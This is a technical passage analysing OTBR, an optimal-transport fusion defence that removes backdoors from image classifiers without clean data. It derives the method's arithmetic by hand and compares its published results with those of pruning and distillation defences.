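Plain fusion is therefore partial pruning. At λ = 0.5, it produces the same network a defender would get by halving the suspect neurons' weights instead of deleting them. This follows from the fusion formula, so it holds for any data and any attack.

OTFusion with equal masses would not change the result in such a case. Each kept neuron matches its twin at zero transport cost, and by the triangle inequality no other pairing has a lower total cost. Lin and colleagues get a different result because they give neurons with a high NWC more mass, which forces the transport to move weights from other neurons into the pruned positions.

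Plain fusion doesn't weaken any backdoor neuron that pruning missed, whatever the value of λ, because that neuron has the same weights in both models. The pruned neurons return with their original weights multiplied by 1 − λ, so dividing by 1 − λ would restore the original model exactly. Halving a neuron's weights doesn't halve the attack success rate. Suppose a trigger adds 12 points to the "airplane" score for an image of a frog, and "frog" leads "airplane" by 5 without the trigger. At half strength the trigger adds 6, and the attack still works. If "frog" leads by 7, the attack fails. The attack success rate after plain fusion should therefore depend on how far the trigger's original effect exceeded the lead it had to overcome, and should vary widely between attacks.

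Lin and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 fit this prediction. They pruned the top 5% of neurons by NWC and then fused the two models without transport, as a comparison for their own method. Their default λ is 0.5.

| Attack | ACC: original | ACC: pruned | ACC: plain fusion | ASR: original | ASR: pruned | ASR: plain fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 91.3 | 85.0 | 91.3 | 95.0 | 1.6 | 81.1 |
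| Blended | 93.5 | 69.1 | 92.1 | 99.9 | 4.7 | 16.8 |
| LF | 93.2 | 54.2 | 91.0 | 99.3 | 0.8 | 60.4 |
| SSBA | 92.9 | 40.6 | 89.8 | 97.9 | 0.0 | 40.6 |

Half-strength neurons recovered nearly all the lost accuracy, but they also allowed BadNets to succeed on four out of five triggered images.

### Batch normalisation

The halving is only approximate in most modern image networks because of batch normalisation. This step takes a channel's output *z* and computes

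$$\gamma\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta,$$

where γ and β are learned numbers and μ and σ are the channel's mean and standard deviation. During training, the network calculates μ and σ from the current batch of images. In use, it relies on stored values, which describe the channel as it was during training and may no longer fit once someone has averaged the weights.

Jordan and colleagues found that paired neurons in two separately trained, aligned networks typically have outputs with a correlation of only about 0.4. If both outputs have the same variance, their average has 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7 times that variance, so the signal loses 30% of its variance in the first layer. The losses build up with depth until the last layers respond almost identically to every image. Jordan and colleagues call this variance collapse. Batch normalisation with stored values cannot correct it, because it still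 divides by the old, larger standard deviation. Layer normalisation partly corrects it by computing fresh statistics for every input. In wide ResNet-20 networks, the average of two networks was 90.3% accurate with layer normalisation, compared with 32.3% with batch normalisation.

Jordan and colleagues' remedy, REPAIR, measures each channel's mean and standard deviation in the two original networks, then rescales the averaged network's channels to match a weighted mean of those values. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, this raised the midpoint's accuracy from 66.0% to 94.1%, close to the originals' 95.5%. But REPAIR needs images. Jordan and colleagues found about 5,000 training examples sufficient, twice as many as data-dependent backdoor defences usually get on CIFAR-10. Lin and colleagues describe no such correction, and a defender without data couldn't apply one using real images.

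A pruned copy and its original mostly avoid variance collapse because their kept neurons are identical, but the pruned channels are the exception. Plain fusion shrinks their output to (1 − λ)*z*, while the stored μ and σ are still those of the original *z*. After normalisation, the gap between a channel's responses to a triggered image and a clean one is 1 − λ times its original size, and the whole response also shifts by −λγμ/σ. Depending on its sign, this shift can suppress the channel further or help it stay active.

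Recomputing μ and σ on clean images would make things worse for the defender. The new values would be (1 − λ)μ and (1 − λ)σ, and

$$\frac{(1-\lambda)z-(1-\lambda)\mu}{(1-\lambda)\sigma}=\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

The channel would return to full strength for any λ below 1. If every pruned filter fed directly into its own batch normalisation, and pruning had left γ and β alone, the reset would restore the original model, including its backdoor. This is also a derivation. Recovery would be only partial in residual networks, because they add some filters' outputs to earlier signals before normalising them. REPAIR itself would not restore the channel's strength, because it targets the weighted mean of the two copies' standard deviations. The pruned copy's channel has a standard deviation of zero, so that mean is (1 − λ)σ, which the fused channel already has.

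### Does the backdoor fade first?

Lin and colleagues suggest that fusion dilutes the backdoor while preserving the clean task. They base this partly on earlier findings that a backdoor is easier to learn than ordinary classification and occupies far fewer neurons. In one BadNets network, RNP almost eliminated the attack by pruning 41 neurons, which also suggests that a backdoor can occupy few neurons.

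The plain-fusion results give the idea some support. Under all four attacks, fusion restored at least 94% of the accuracy lost to pruning, but a smaller share of the lost attack success: 13% for Blended, 41% for SSBA, 61% for LF and 85% for BadNets. Halving the same neurons therefore weakened the backdoor more than it weakened the classifier.

But this doesn't show that the number of neurons is the reason. Plain fusion multiplies every pruned neuron by the same factor, whatever its task. Lin and colleagues chose those neurons because they seemed tied to the backdoor, so fusion probably weakened most of the backdoor's neurons but only some of the clean task's. A backdoor spread over many neurons would also fade if the pruning found them all, while one confined to a few could survive if their signal were strong enough, as may have happened with BadNets. The comparison also covers only four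 attacks on one dataset, all with 10% of the training images poisoned.

Dilution also depends on the partner having lost the backdoor. In *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) took a network with an SSBA backdoor, fine-tuned a copy slightly, and trained a curved path of low-loss models between the two. With the target label counted as correct, the loss on triggered images stayed low along the whole path, so the attack kept working. They conclude that fusion struggles to remove a backdoor when both models lie in the same loss basin for triggered images as well as clean ones. Plain fusion with a pruned copy can do better only to the extent that pruning has moved the copy out of the backdoor's basin.

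## How is a pruned model fused with the backdoored original?

Optimal Transport-based Backdoor Repairing (OTBR), which Lin and colleagues presented at AAAI 2025, alters the pruned copy before averaging it with the original. It fills each pruned position with a mixture of weights from the same layer's neurons. The method needs the backdoored model's weights and random noise, but no real images. Against the BadNets attack on CIFAR-10, plain fusion left an attack success rate (ASR) of 81.1%, while OTBR left 1.1%. The arithmetic can be done by hand for a small layer, but it doesn't fully explain that gap.

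### Pruning with random noise

OTBR first ranks neurons for pruning by neuron weight change (NWC), which is how much a neuron's weights change in total during unlearning. Lin and colleagues' earlier defence unlearned on clean images, but OTBR uses noise. Each noise image is a 3 × 32 × 32 array of random numbers between 0 and 1, the same shape as a CIFAR-10 image, with a random label from the network's classes. The defender can read the number of classes off the network's output layer.

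Starting from the backdoored model's weights, OTBR raises the loss on these pairs:

$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x_r,y_r)}\big[\mathcal{L}(f(x_r;\theta),y_r)\big].$$

Here $x_r$ is a noise image, $y_r$ is its random label, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the label. By default, unlearning takes 20 steps with 256 noise images each, or 5,120 images in total. Lin and colleagues kept the noise images at 32 × 32 pixels even for Tiny ImageNet, whose images are 64 × 64.

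The earlier defence stopped at a chosen accuracy. A defender without data can't do that, so OTBR sets the number of steps to 20 in advance. The defender has no direct way to tell whether 20 is too few or too many for a particular network.

OTBR then computes every neuron's NWC from the original and unlearned weights and discards the unlearned network. It copies the original network and prunes the 5% of neurons with the highest NWC from the copy. In the network that Wu and Wang pruned, 5% would be about 240 neurons.

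Lin and colleagues rank the neurons of all layers together by NWC, which probably favours layers whose neurons have more weights. NWC adds up how much each of a neuron's weights changes, so neurons with more weights tend to score higher. In a standard ResNet-18, a typical filter near the input has 576 weights and one near the output has 4,608. If every weight changed by the same amount, the later filter's NWC would be eight times as large. The method as described does not correct for this. A backdoor in the later layers would be easy to find with this ranking, but one that depended on small early filters might be missed.

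### Why noise can stand in for clean images

Unlearning noise appears to indicate which neurons change most when a network unlearns triggered images, even though the network never learned to classify noise. The most direct evidence is a pair of plots for BadNets and Blended. Lin and colleagues unlearned each network on noise and, separately, on triggered images, then compared the NWCs in the last convolutional layer. As with clean images, they report a positive correlation but give no coefficient.

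They also offer an explanation, based on how clean accuracy (ACC) and ASR move as unlearning proceeds:

| | First few steps | After more steps |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning on clean images | Only ACC falls | ACC low, ASR high |
| Unlearning on noise | ACC and ASR both fall | ACC low, ASR high |

Lin and colleagues infer from the similar final scores that both runs change the neurons in similar ways, but this is weak evidence because two networks could reach those scores by changing different neurons. With ten equally common classes, a network that answered "airplane" to every image would have an ACC of 10% and, if "airplane" were the target label, an ASR of 100%. Low ACC with high ASR therefore suggests that the network has come to favour the target label on almost any input, but it doesn't show which weights changed. The NWC plots are better evidence because they compare the neurons directly.

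The loss function suggests why noise might lead to the same outcome. Let $z_k$ be the network's score for class *k*, $p_k$ the resulting probability, and *K* the number of classes. For a single label, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to $z_k$ is $p_k-1$ if *k* is the label and $p_k$ otherwise. With random labels, each class is the label one time in *K*, so the average gradient is

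$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial z_k}=p_k-\frac{1}{K}.$$

Unlearning moves in the direction of this gradient, so it raises the score of any class with an above-average probability and lowers the others. Suppose a ten-class network gives a noise image a 30% chance of being an airplane and divides the rest evenly, about 7.8% per class. The gradient is 0.20 for "airplane" and about −0.022 for each of the others, so the next step increases airplane's lead.

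Random unlearning therefore amplifies whatever bias the network already has. In a backdoored network, that bias may well be towards the target label. When Wu and Wang perturbed the weights of such networks, most misclassified inputs also received that label. If unlearning on noise favours the same label, the largest gradients should tend to reach neurons strongly connected to it, including the backdoor neurons. This would explain both the high final ASR and the correlation in NWC. It doesn't explain why ASR falls during the first few steps, and a network strongly biased towards another class on noise might behave differently.

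For clean unlearning, Lin and colleagues also had measurements of how neurons' responses changed. They did not publish the same measurements for noise.

### Giving the suspect positions more mass

The second stage adapts Singh and Jaggi's OTFusion. The pruned copy is the source and the backdoored original is the target, so the fused model keeps all of the original's neuron positions. Singh and Jaggi reversed these roles when they repaired ordinary pruned networks.

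The main change is to the masses, which OTFusion sets equal within each layer. Singh and Jaggi suggested giving more mass to important neurons, with importance measured as a neuron's average output times its standard deviation over some sample images, but they left this to future work. OTBR needs no images for its masses, and it gives the most mass to the positions that the defender most wants to overwrite. For a layer with *n* neurons in the pruned copy and *m* in the original, the masses are

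$$\alpha_i=\frac{1}{n},\qquad \beta_j=\frac{\text{NWC}_j}{\sum_{k=1}^{m}\text{NWC}_k}.$$

If pruning sets a neuron to zero without removing it, that neuron still counts towards *n* and has a mass of 1/*n*.

The procedure starts at the first layer with a pruned neuron, since the two models are identical below it. At each layer *l*, OTBR does the following:

1. It adjusts the pruned copy's incoming weights to match the rearranged layer below. Each row of $\theta_{pn}$ holds one neuron's weights:

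$$\hat\theta^{(l)}_{pn}=\theta^{(l)}_{pn}\,T^{(l-1)}\,\text{diag}\big(1/\beta^{(l-1)}\big).$$

At the starting layer, this changes nothing.

2. It sets the masses α and β for the layer's neurons.

3. It computes the cost of matching each neuron *i* in the pruned copy with each neuron *j* in the original:

$$C^{(l)}_{ij}=\big\|\theta^{(l)i}_{pn}-\theta^{(l)j}_{bd}\big\|^2.$$

4. It finds the transport map $T^{(l)}$, the cheapest way to move the masses α onto the masses β.

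5. It builds a transported neuron for every position, mixing the pruned copy's neurons in the proportions given by the map:

$$\tilde\theta^{(l)}_{pn}=\text{diag}\big(1/\beta^{(l)}\big)\,T^{(l)\top}\,\hat\theta^{(l)}_{pn}.$$

6. It averages the transported layer with the original one, using a balance coefficient λ of 0.5 by default:

$$\theta^{*(l)}=\lambda\,\tilde\theta^{(l)}_{pn}+(1-\lambda)\,\theta^{(l)}_{bd}.$$

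Then it moves up to the next layer and repeats the process until it reaches the last one.

OTBR calculates the cost in step 3 from the pruned copy's weights as they were before the adjustment in step 1, whereas Singh and Jaggi use the adjusted weights. In OTBR, a neuron that was not pruned therefore always has zero cost to its own counterpart in the original, however much the layers below have changed.

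### One layer by hand

Suppose a layer has three neurons with three incoming weights each. In the backdoored model, the first two neurons have weights (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) and do ordinary work. The third, the suspected backdoor neuron, has weights (0, 0, 3) and responds strongly to an input that only the trigger activates. The three neurons' NWCs are 1, 1 and 2. In the pruned copy, the third neuron's weights are (0, 0, 0).

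Each of the three neurons in the pruned copy has a mass of 1/3. The positions in the original must receive 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. Each cell below gives the cost of a match, followed by the mass moved by the plan with the lowest total cost.

| From the pruned copy | To (1, 0, 0) | To (0, 1, 0) | To the suspect (0, 0, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | cost 0, moves 1/4 | cost 2, moves 0 | cost 10, moves 1/12 |
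| (0, 1, 0) | cost 2, moves 0 | cost 0, moves 1/4 | cost 10, moves 1/12 |
| (0, 0, 0) | cost 1, moves 0 | cost 1, moves 0 | cost 9, moves 1/3 |

Each clean neuron fills its own position at zero cost and has 1/12 left over. That surplus goes to the suspect neuron's position, the only one with room for it, because the zeroed neuron can't supply all the mass needed there. The total cost is 14/3. Diverting some of the zeroed neuron's mass to a clean position would raise the total, because a clean neuron would then have to send more to the suspect's position. Using the plain distance instead of its square gives the same map.

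The transported neuron in the suspect position is a weighted average of everything that arrived there:

$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{12}(1,0,0)+\tfrac{1}{12}(0,1,0)+\tfrac13(0,0,0)}{\tfrac12}=\left(\tfrac16,\tfrac16,0\right).$$

Averaging it with the original suspect gives

$$\tfrac12\left(\tfrac16,\tfrac16,0\right)+\tfrac12(0,0,3)=\left(\tfrac1{12},\tfrac1{12},1.5\right).$$

Plain averaging gives (0, 0, 1.5). The two clean neurons come out unchanged in both cases.

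This shows what the map does, but not why ASR falls further. The weight that responds to the trigger is 1.5 with or without transport, and this neuron differs only in a small response to the two ordinary inputs.

Moving some of a neuron's mass to another position doesn't weaken that neuron, either. Both clean neurons kept their full weights after a quarter of their mass moved to the suspect position, because each transported neuron is an average of whatever arrives at its position. Lin and colleagues plotted the size of each neuron's weights in a network with a BadNets backdoor and saw a slight drop in the unpruned neurons and a rapid recovery in some pruned ones. They describe the unpruned neurons as being "intensively transported" to those pruned positions. That description fits the recovery but doesn't explain the drop, which probably comes from mixing different neurons' weights, since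 an average of dissimilar weights tends to be smaller than the weights themselves.

### Suspects that pruning missed

Transport makes a bigger difference when pruning has missed a backdoor neuron, which plain fusion would leave at full strength. Suppose the suspect neuron in the example had stayed at (0, 0, 3) in the pruned copy. Its position would still have to receive a mass of 1/2, but only 1/3 could come from its own counterpart. The other 1/6, a third of its mixture, would come from the clean neurons.

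| State of the suspect in the pruned copy | After plain averaging | After OTBR |
|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | (0, 0, 1.5) | (1/12, 1/12, 1.5) |
| Missed by pruning | (0, 0, 3) | (1/12, 1/12, 2.5) |
| Removed entirely | Not possible, as the layers differ in size | (1/4, 1/4, 1.5) |

The formulas allow "pruned" to mean either zeroed or removed, and the last row shows why the difference matters. With only two neurons left in the copy, all the mass arriving at the suspect position comes from clean neurons, and the fused neuron responds three times as strongly to ordinary inputs.

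More generally, consider a surviving neuron whose NWC is *r* times its layer's average, with *r* greater than 1. If it fills as much of its own position as it can, it supplies a share of 1/*r*. After fusion, the share of the neuron's own weights is

$$(1-\lambda)+\frac{\lambda}{r}.$$

At λ = 0.5, this is 75% for a neuron with twice the average NWC and 62.5% for one with four times the average. A surviving neuron usually fills its own position first, because its cost there is zero. With squared distances, this may not hold when several neurons have similar weights.

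Ordinary neurons can lose strength in the same way. OTBR ranks neurons across the whole network for pruning, but it sets the masses by dividing each neuron's NWC by the total for its layer. Unless every neuron in a layer changed equally, some will have an above-average NWC for that layer, even if none is related to the backdoor. Transport mixes other neurons' weights into these neurons too. This may partly explain why OTBR had lower clean accuracy than plain fusion in all four attacks where Lin and colleagues compared the two.

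### What changes in the next layer

Step 1 also changes how strongly the next layer responds to the suspect. Suppose a neuron in that layer has weights $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ on the three neurons in the example. Pruning set the suspect's own weights to zero, but it left $v_3$ in place. The transport map leaves $v_1$ and $v_2$ alone and replaces $v_3$ with

$$\frac{\tfrac1{12}v_1+\tfrac1{12}v_2+\tfrac13v_3}{\tfrac12}=\tfrac16v_1+\tfrac16v_2+\tfrac23v_3.$$

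Singh and Jaggi describe this adjustment as a convex combination, meaning a weighted average whose shares add up to one. If the next layer's neuron isn't itself a suspect and fills its own position, averaging with the original then gives

$$\tfrac1{12}v_1+\tfrac1{12}v_2+\tfrac56v_3.$$

For example, suppose the next neuron is the score for "airplane", the target label, and has weights (0, 0, 2), so it responds only to the suspect neuron. One unit of trigger signal adds 3 × 2 = 6 to the airplane score in the original model, 1.5 × 2 = 3 after plain fusion, and 1.5 × 5/3 = 2.5 after OTBR. If the correct label led airplane by 2.8 points without the trigger, the attack would still succeed after plain fusion but fail after OTBR.

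The effect grows with the suspect's NWC. As the NWC rises far above the layer's average, the suspect's own outgoing weight makes up a smaller share of the transported weight. If the other weights in the mixture average about zero, fusion then leaves about half of the outgoing weight and half of the incoming weights, so the trigger's signal drops to nearly a quarter, compared with half under plain fusion. The connection weakens much less if the neighbours also have large positive weights on the target label. The new connection also lets ordinary features affect the airplane score. In the example, each of the first two inputs now adds 1/12 × 5/3, or about 0.14, where it previously added nothing.

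Lin and colleagues don't discuss this effect, but it follows from their first step. It is one possible reason transport could reduce ASR when the suspect's own weights are no weaker than under plain fusion. It is unknown how much of the actual reduction comes from this effect.

### The output layer and batch normalisation

The output layer may also contribute. Each of its neurons represents a class, so the first neuron means "airplane" in both models. Singh and Jaggi therefore expected this layer's map to match every class with itself, and it almost exactly did. That result depends on equal masses. Taken literally, OTBR's algorithm also applies NWC masses to the last layer, which forces some mass to move between classes.

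Suppose the target label accounts for 30% of the last layer's NWC in a ten-class network. Its position requires a mass of 0.3, but its counterpart can supply only 0.1, so two thirds of its transported weights come from other classes. After fusion, the target label keeps about 67% of its own weights. This would weaken the attack even if the backdoor in the layers below were intact. A large NWC for the target label is plausible, since unlearning seems to push the network towards that label. Lin and colleagues do not specify whether they treat the output layer separately.

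They also don't explain what happens to batch normalisation. OTFusion is little help here, because Singh and Jaggi left batch normalisation out of their experiments and set all biases to zero. They suggest one could multiply the batch-normalisation parameters by the transport map, as with the weights.

That choice would affect how much of the backdoor remains. Suppose the three channels in the example have stored standard deviations of 1, 1 and 3. If the fused model keeps the original values, the suspect's trigger response after normalisation is half its original strength. If OTBR transports and averages the standard deviations too, the suspect's becomes

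$$\tfrac1{12}\cdot1+\tfrac1{12}\cdot1+\tfrac56\cdot3=\tfrac83.$$

Dividing by this smaller number raises the remaining response to about 56% of the original. The difference is small for one channel but could build up over several layers.

The published algorithm has only one transport map from the layer below, but residual networks, which most of the experiments use, add together the outputs of two layers that can have different maps. Anyone rebuilding OTBR from the description alone would also have to decide how to combine these maps, and might get somewhat different scores.

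### Does transport move clean function?

Lin and colleagues offer what they call a possible explanation for OTBR's success. The pruned model they start from has no backdoor. Transport moves the clean function of its remaining neurons to the nearest backdoored positions, and averaging the result with the original model dilutes the backdoor while keeping the clean function.

Lin and colleagues' starting assumption is roughly right for the attacks they examined. It rests on their earlier pruning experiments, where they zeroed neurons until ASR fell to 0.05% or less, and they needed the trigger to find that point. OTBR ranks neurons using noise and always prunes 5%, so it may not prune enough. Under the Blended attack, its pruned copy had a higher ASR (4.7%) than the final fused model (1.6%). Pruning had therefore left some of the backdoor in place, and the later steps must have weakened it.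 Transport can do this by diluting suspect neurons that pruning missed, whereas plain fusion with the same pruned copy raised the ASR.

There is less evidence that transport carries over useful clean function. If the suspect positions gained useful ordinary features, OTBR should recover at least as much accuracy as plain fusion, other things being equal. Under SSBA, OTBR reached 85.3%, compared with 89.8% for plain fusion. The gap was smaller under the other three attacks and almost zero under Blended. Transport might still carry over some useful function while other parts of the procedure reduce accuracy by more, but these scores show no net benefit. Most of the accuracy recovery probably comes from the original model's half of the average, which plain fusion also includes.

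Dilution is better supported. Lin and colleagues compared neurons' outputs in the last convolutional layer before and after OTBR. High-NWC neurons responded less to both clean and triggered images after OTBR, and the drop was larger for triggered ones. However, plain fusion should also weaken the pruned neurons, and Lin and colleagues did not plot its effect for comparison, so their figure shows that OTBR suppresses suspect neurons but not what transport adds.

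The comparison of different masses comes closer to isolating the effect of transport. The version with equal masses should amount to plain fusion. With random masses, OTBR still mixes neurons, but in arbitrary positions. Neither version worked reliably, so where the mixing happens matters. This supports using NWC to set the masses, but it doesn't show whether the benefit comes from diluting suspect neurons that pruning missed, weakening the connections to the next layer or changing the output layer. Someone with the trigger could find out by applying these changes one at a time and measuring ASR after each.

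## How well does optimal-transport fusion work?

In the main experiment by Lin and colleagues, OTBR was the only one of seven defences that met their standard of success against every attack. On average it lowered attack success more than any other defence, but on CIFAR-10 it also lowered clean accuracy more than most. Nearly all the evidence comes from the paper that introduced OTBR. Its experiments used small images and convolutional networks, and the attackers did not design their backdoors to survive OTBR.

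### Sixteen cases, seven defences

Lin and colleagues planted the backdoors in PreAct-ResNet18, an 18-layer residual network. They poisoned 10% of the training images and used class 0 as the target label. They ran all seven recurring attacks on CIFAR-10, five of them on Tiny ImageNet and four on CIFAR-100 (which has as many images as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes), for a total of 16 cases.

Four of the six methods compared with OTBR were the pruning methods Fine-Pruning, ANP, RNP and CLP. The fifth, Neural Attention Distillation (NAD), uses one network as a teacher to train a cleaner student. The sixth, i-BAU, searches for changes to clean images that might act as triggers, then trains the network to ignore them. CLP and OTBR used no images. RNP used 0.5% of the training set because it did poorly with more, and the other four methods used 5%.

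Lin and colleagues counted a defence as successful if it lost less than 10 points of clean accuracy (ACC) and brought the attack success rate (ASR) below 20%. The averages below cover all 16 cases.

| Method | Clean images needed? | Average ACC drop (points) | Average ASR drop (points) | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-Pruning | Yes | 1.51 | 53.39 | 8 of 16 |
| NAD | Yes | 2.64 | 70.11 | 9 of 16 |
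| ANP | Yes | 2.55 | 72.51 | 10 of 16 |
| i-BAU | Yes | 3.87 | 52.33 | 5 of 16 |
| RNP | Yes | 12.17 | 83.02 | 7 of 16 |
| CLP | No | 3.73 | 16.57 | 2 of 16 |
| OTBR | No | 2.97 | 93.66 | 16 of 16 |

OTBR ranks fourth on accuracy, about half a point behind ANP and a point and a half behind Fine-Pruning. It has the lowest ASR, by a margin much larger than these accuracy gaps. RNP has the next-lowest ASR, but it lost four times as much accuracy as OTBR. CLP, the only other data-free method, left the attack working in 14 of the 16 cases.

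The individual cases are less one-sided. The last column below lists every rival that had both higher accuracy and a lower ASR than OTBR.

| Dataset | Attack | ACC before | ACC after OTBR | ASR before | ASR after OTBR | Rivals better on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BadNets | 91.3 | 90.1 | 95.0 | 1.1 | None |
| CIFAR-10 | Blended | 93.5 | 92.0 | 99.9 | 1.6 | None |
| CIFAR-10 | Input-aware | 90.7 | 86.5 | 98.3 | 0.4 | Fine-Pruning |
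| CIFAR-10 | LF | 93.2 | 87.7 | 99.3 | 9.7 | RNP |
| CIFAR-10 | SSBA | 92.9 | 85.3 | 97.9 | 9.5 | i-BAU |
| CIFAR-10 | Trojan | 93.4 | 90.6 | 100.0 | 7.5 | NAD, RNP |
| CIFAR-10 | WaNet | 91.3 | 88.1 | 89.7 | 10.9 | Fine-Pruning, ANP, i-BAU, RNP |
| Tiny ImageNet | BadNets | 56.2 | 54.1 | 100.0 | 0.0 | None |
| Tiny ImageNet | Input-aware | 57.5 | 51.4 | 98.9 | 0.0 | None |
| Tiny ImageNet | SSBA | 55.2 | 54.2 | 97.7 | 3.9 | None |
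| Tiny ImageNet | Trojan | 55.9 | 53.9 | 100.0 | 0.1 | None |
| Tiny ImageNet | WaNet | 56.8 | 55.6 | 99.5 | 0.0 | None |
| CIFAR-100 | BadNets | 67.2 | 66.8 | 87.4 | 0.0 | None |
| CIFAR-100 | Input-aware | 65.2 | 59.6 | 98.6 | 4.2 | Fine-Pruning |
| CIFAR-100 | SSBA | 69.1 | 66.9 | 97.2 | 1.3 | None |
| CIFAR-100 | WaNet | 64.0 | 62.9 | 97.7 | 8.2 | NAD |

At least one rival beat OTBR outright in seven cases, including five of the seven on CIFAR-10, and all the rivals that did so had access to clean images. But the winner varied from case to case, and a defender who doesn't know which attack they face cannot choose Fine-Pruning for Input-aware and i-BAU for SSBA. Fine-Pruning worked very well against Input-aware on CIFAR-10 but left Blended with an ASR of 99.3%. OTBR's advantage is that it never failed badly.

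Training on clean images can raise a network's accuracy as well as remove the backdoor, but fusion apparently can't raise accuracy. Under the Input-aware attack on CIFAR-10, Fine-Pruning raised accuracy from 90.7% to 91.7%, and NAD raised it to 93.2%. OTBR lowered accuracy in all 16 cases. This matters most on CIFAR-10, where its average accuracy of 88.6% was higher only than i-BAU's. On Tiny ImageNet, OTBR averaged 53.8%, higher than all five methods that used images, the best of which averaged 52.3%.

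OTBR reduced clean accuracy most against SSBA on CIFAR-10, where the share of clean images the network misclassified rose from 7.1% to 14.7%. Against Input-aware, accuracy fell by between 4 and 6 points on all three datasets. The highest remaining ASR was 10.9%, against WaNet on CIFAR-10. OTBR outperformed the other methods most clearly against Blended on CIFAR-10, where none of them brought the ASR below 50%. Lin and colleagues didn't test Blended or LF on the other two datasets, so it's unclear whether OTBR would have the same advantage there.

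### What transport adds to pruning and averaging

To separate the steps, Lin and colleagues ran the full transport fusion on the same four pruned CIFAR-10 networks they had used for plain averaging.

| Attack | ACC: pruned | ACC: plain averaging | ACC: OTBR | ASR: pruned | ASR: plain averaging | ASR: OTBR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 85.0 | 91.3 | 90.1 | 1.6 | 81.1 | 1.1 |
| Blended | 69.1 | 92.1 | 92.0 | 4.7 | 16.8 | 1.6 |
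| LF | 54.2 | 91.0 | 87.7 | 0.8 | 60.4 | 9.7 |
| SSBA | 40.6 | 89.8 | 85.3 | 0.0 | 40.6 | 9.5 |

Plain averaging behaves like partial pruning, as expected, with accuracy and ASR between those of the pruned copy and the original in every row. Transport then removes most of the remaining attack. Under BadNets, it lowers ASR by 80 points and accuracy by 1.2 points, which is an excellent trade-off. The trade-off is worse for SSBA, where ASR drops by 31 points and accuracy by about 4.5.

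Only the Blended result is clearly one that partial pruning would not produce, because OTBR's ASR there is lower than the pruned copy's. For BadNets, the gap of 1.08% against 1.56% is about 43 of 9,000 triggered images, and both figures are close to the rate at which a network without a backdoor would mislabel images. Under LF and SSBA, fusion restored some of the attack, but far less than plain averaging did.

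Lin and colleagues report only one result per attack for plain averaging, presumably at their default balance coefficient λ of 0.5, which leaves suspect neurons at half strength. A defender could choose λ = 0.8 and leave them at a fifth of their strength. Under BadNets, even full pruning keeps 85% accuracy, so stronger plain averaging might get close to OTBR's scores without transport. This would be riskier under SSBA, where the fully pruned network is only 41% accurate. A fair test would vary λ for both kinds of fusion and compare the best accuracy each can reach at a given ASR.

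Transport worked reliably only when neuron weight change (NWC) set the target masses, not when the masses were equal or random. Lin and colleagues tested all three versions on Blended, Input-aware, LF, SSBA, Trojan and SIG (an attack outside the main seven that poisons training images without changing their labels). They explain that equal and random masses have no connection to the backdoor and so cannot direct the transport. That explanation is convincing, but because both alternatives discard the NWC ranking, the comparison doesn't show whether transport uses the ranking better than a simpler rule would, such as shrinking each neuron in proportion to its NWC.

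### How much the settings matter

Lin and colleagues varied four settings, always on CIFAR-10 with a BadNets backdoor and 10% poisoning. BadNets is one of the easier cases for OTBR, so the safe ranges of these settings may be narrower against SSBA or LF.

They varied λ from 0.1 to 1.0, where 1.0 means using the transported model alone. Higher values lowered both ASR and accuracy, and they recommend staying between 0.4 and 0.8. They also varied the share of neurons pruned from 1% to 30%. With the default 20 unlearning steps, pruning anywhere from 5% (the default) to 25% gave a successful defence. They also tried 5, 40 and 80 steps, and found that pruning a larger share of neurons tended to require more steps.

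A data-free defender couldn't repeat this tuning on a suspect network, so it counts in OTBR's favour that the paper gives one set of defaults for such varied attacks and datasets. However, the paper doesn't describe choosing those defaults on separate networks from those used for its reported results.

The fourth setting was the largest label, *G*, that OTBR can assign to a noise image. The correct value for CIFAR-10 is 9, because the classes run from 0 to 9. OTBR worked for *G* between 4 and 9, while smaller values could make it fail. The authors don't explain why, but the gradient of the unlearning loss suggests a reason. If OTBR draws labels evenly from 0 to *G*, the average gradient for the score of class *k* is

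$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial z_k}=\begin{cases}p_k-\dfrac{1}{G+1} & \text{if } k\le G,\\[2mm] p_k & \text{if } k>G,\end{cases}$$

where $p_k$ is the probability the network gives to class *k*. The target label here was class 0, which is among the possible labels for every *G*. At *G* = 9, unlearning raises the target's score whenever the network gives it a probability above 10% on noise. At *G* = 1, the probability has to exceed 50%. Below that, unlearning pushes the network away from the target label, and the weights that change most may no longer be those of the backdoor.

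If this explanation is right, the result depends on the choice of target. If the attacker had chosen class 9, a smaller *G* would have excluded the target from the random labels, and unlearning would always have raised the target's score. The experiment is also poor evidence about networks that really have only two or three classes, because *G* would match the output layer in those networks.

### Run time, other architectures and fewer poisoned images

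On one graphics card, OTBR took 3.1 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 2.2 seconds for Tiny ImageNet. Lin and colleagues timed CLP at about 8 seconds on both datasets. Zheng and colleagues had reported under three seconds for CLP on an ordinary processor, so which method is faster may depend on the implementation. Both methods are fast enough that speed shouldn't decide between them.

Architecture matters much more. Lin and colleagues compared the two data-free methods on CIFAR-10 using VGG19-BN, a 19-layer network without residual connections, and the standard ResNet18.

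| Network | Attack | ACC: original | ACC: CLP | ACC: OTBR | ASR: original | ASR: CLP | ASR: OTBR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19-BN | LF | 83.3 | 82.0 | 80.7 | 93.8 | 14.6 | 18.4 |
| VGG19-BN | Trojan | 91.6 | 90.6 | 88.1 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 0.1 |
| ResNet18 | BadNets | 91.7 | 91.5 | 84.6 | 94.8 | 9.0 | 8.1 |
| ResNet18 | Input-aware | 91.8 | 91.3 | 91.1 | 93.0 | 1.7 | 2.2 |

OTBR again met the success standard in every case, though its ASR of 18.4% under LF was close to the limit. CLP did better on both scores in two of the four cases. In a third, BadNets on ResNet18, it kept nearly 7 points more accuracy than OTBR, but its ASR was a point higher. CLP failed completely against Trojan on VGG19-BN, where OTBR almost eliminated the attack.

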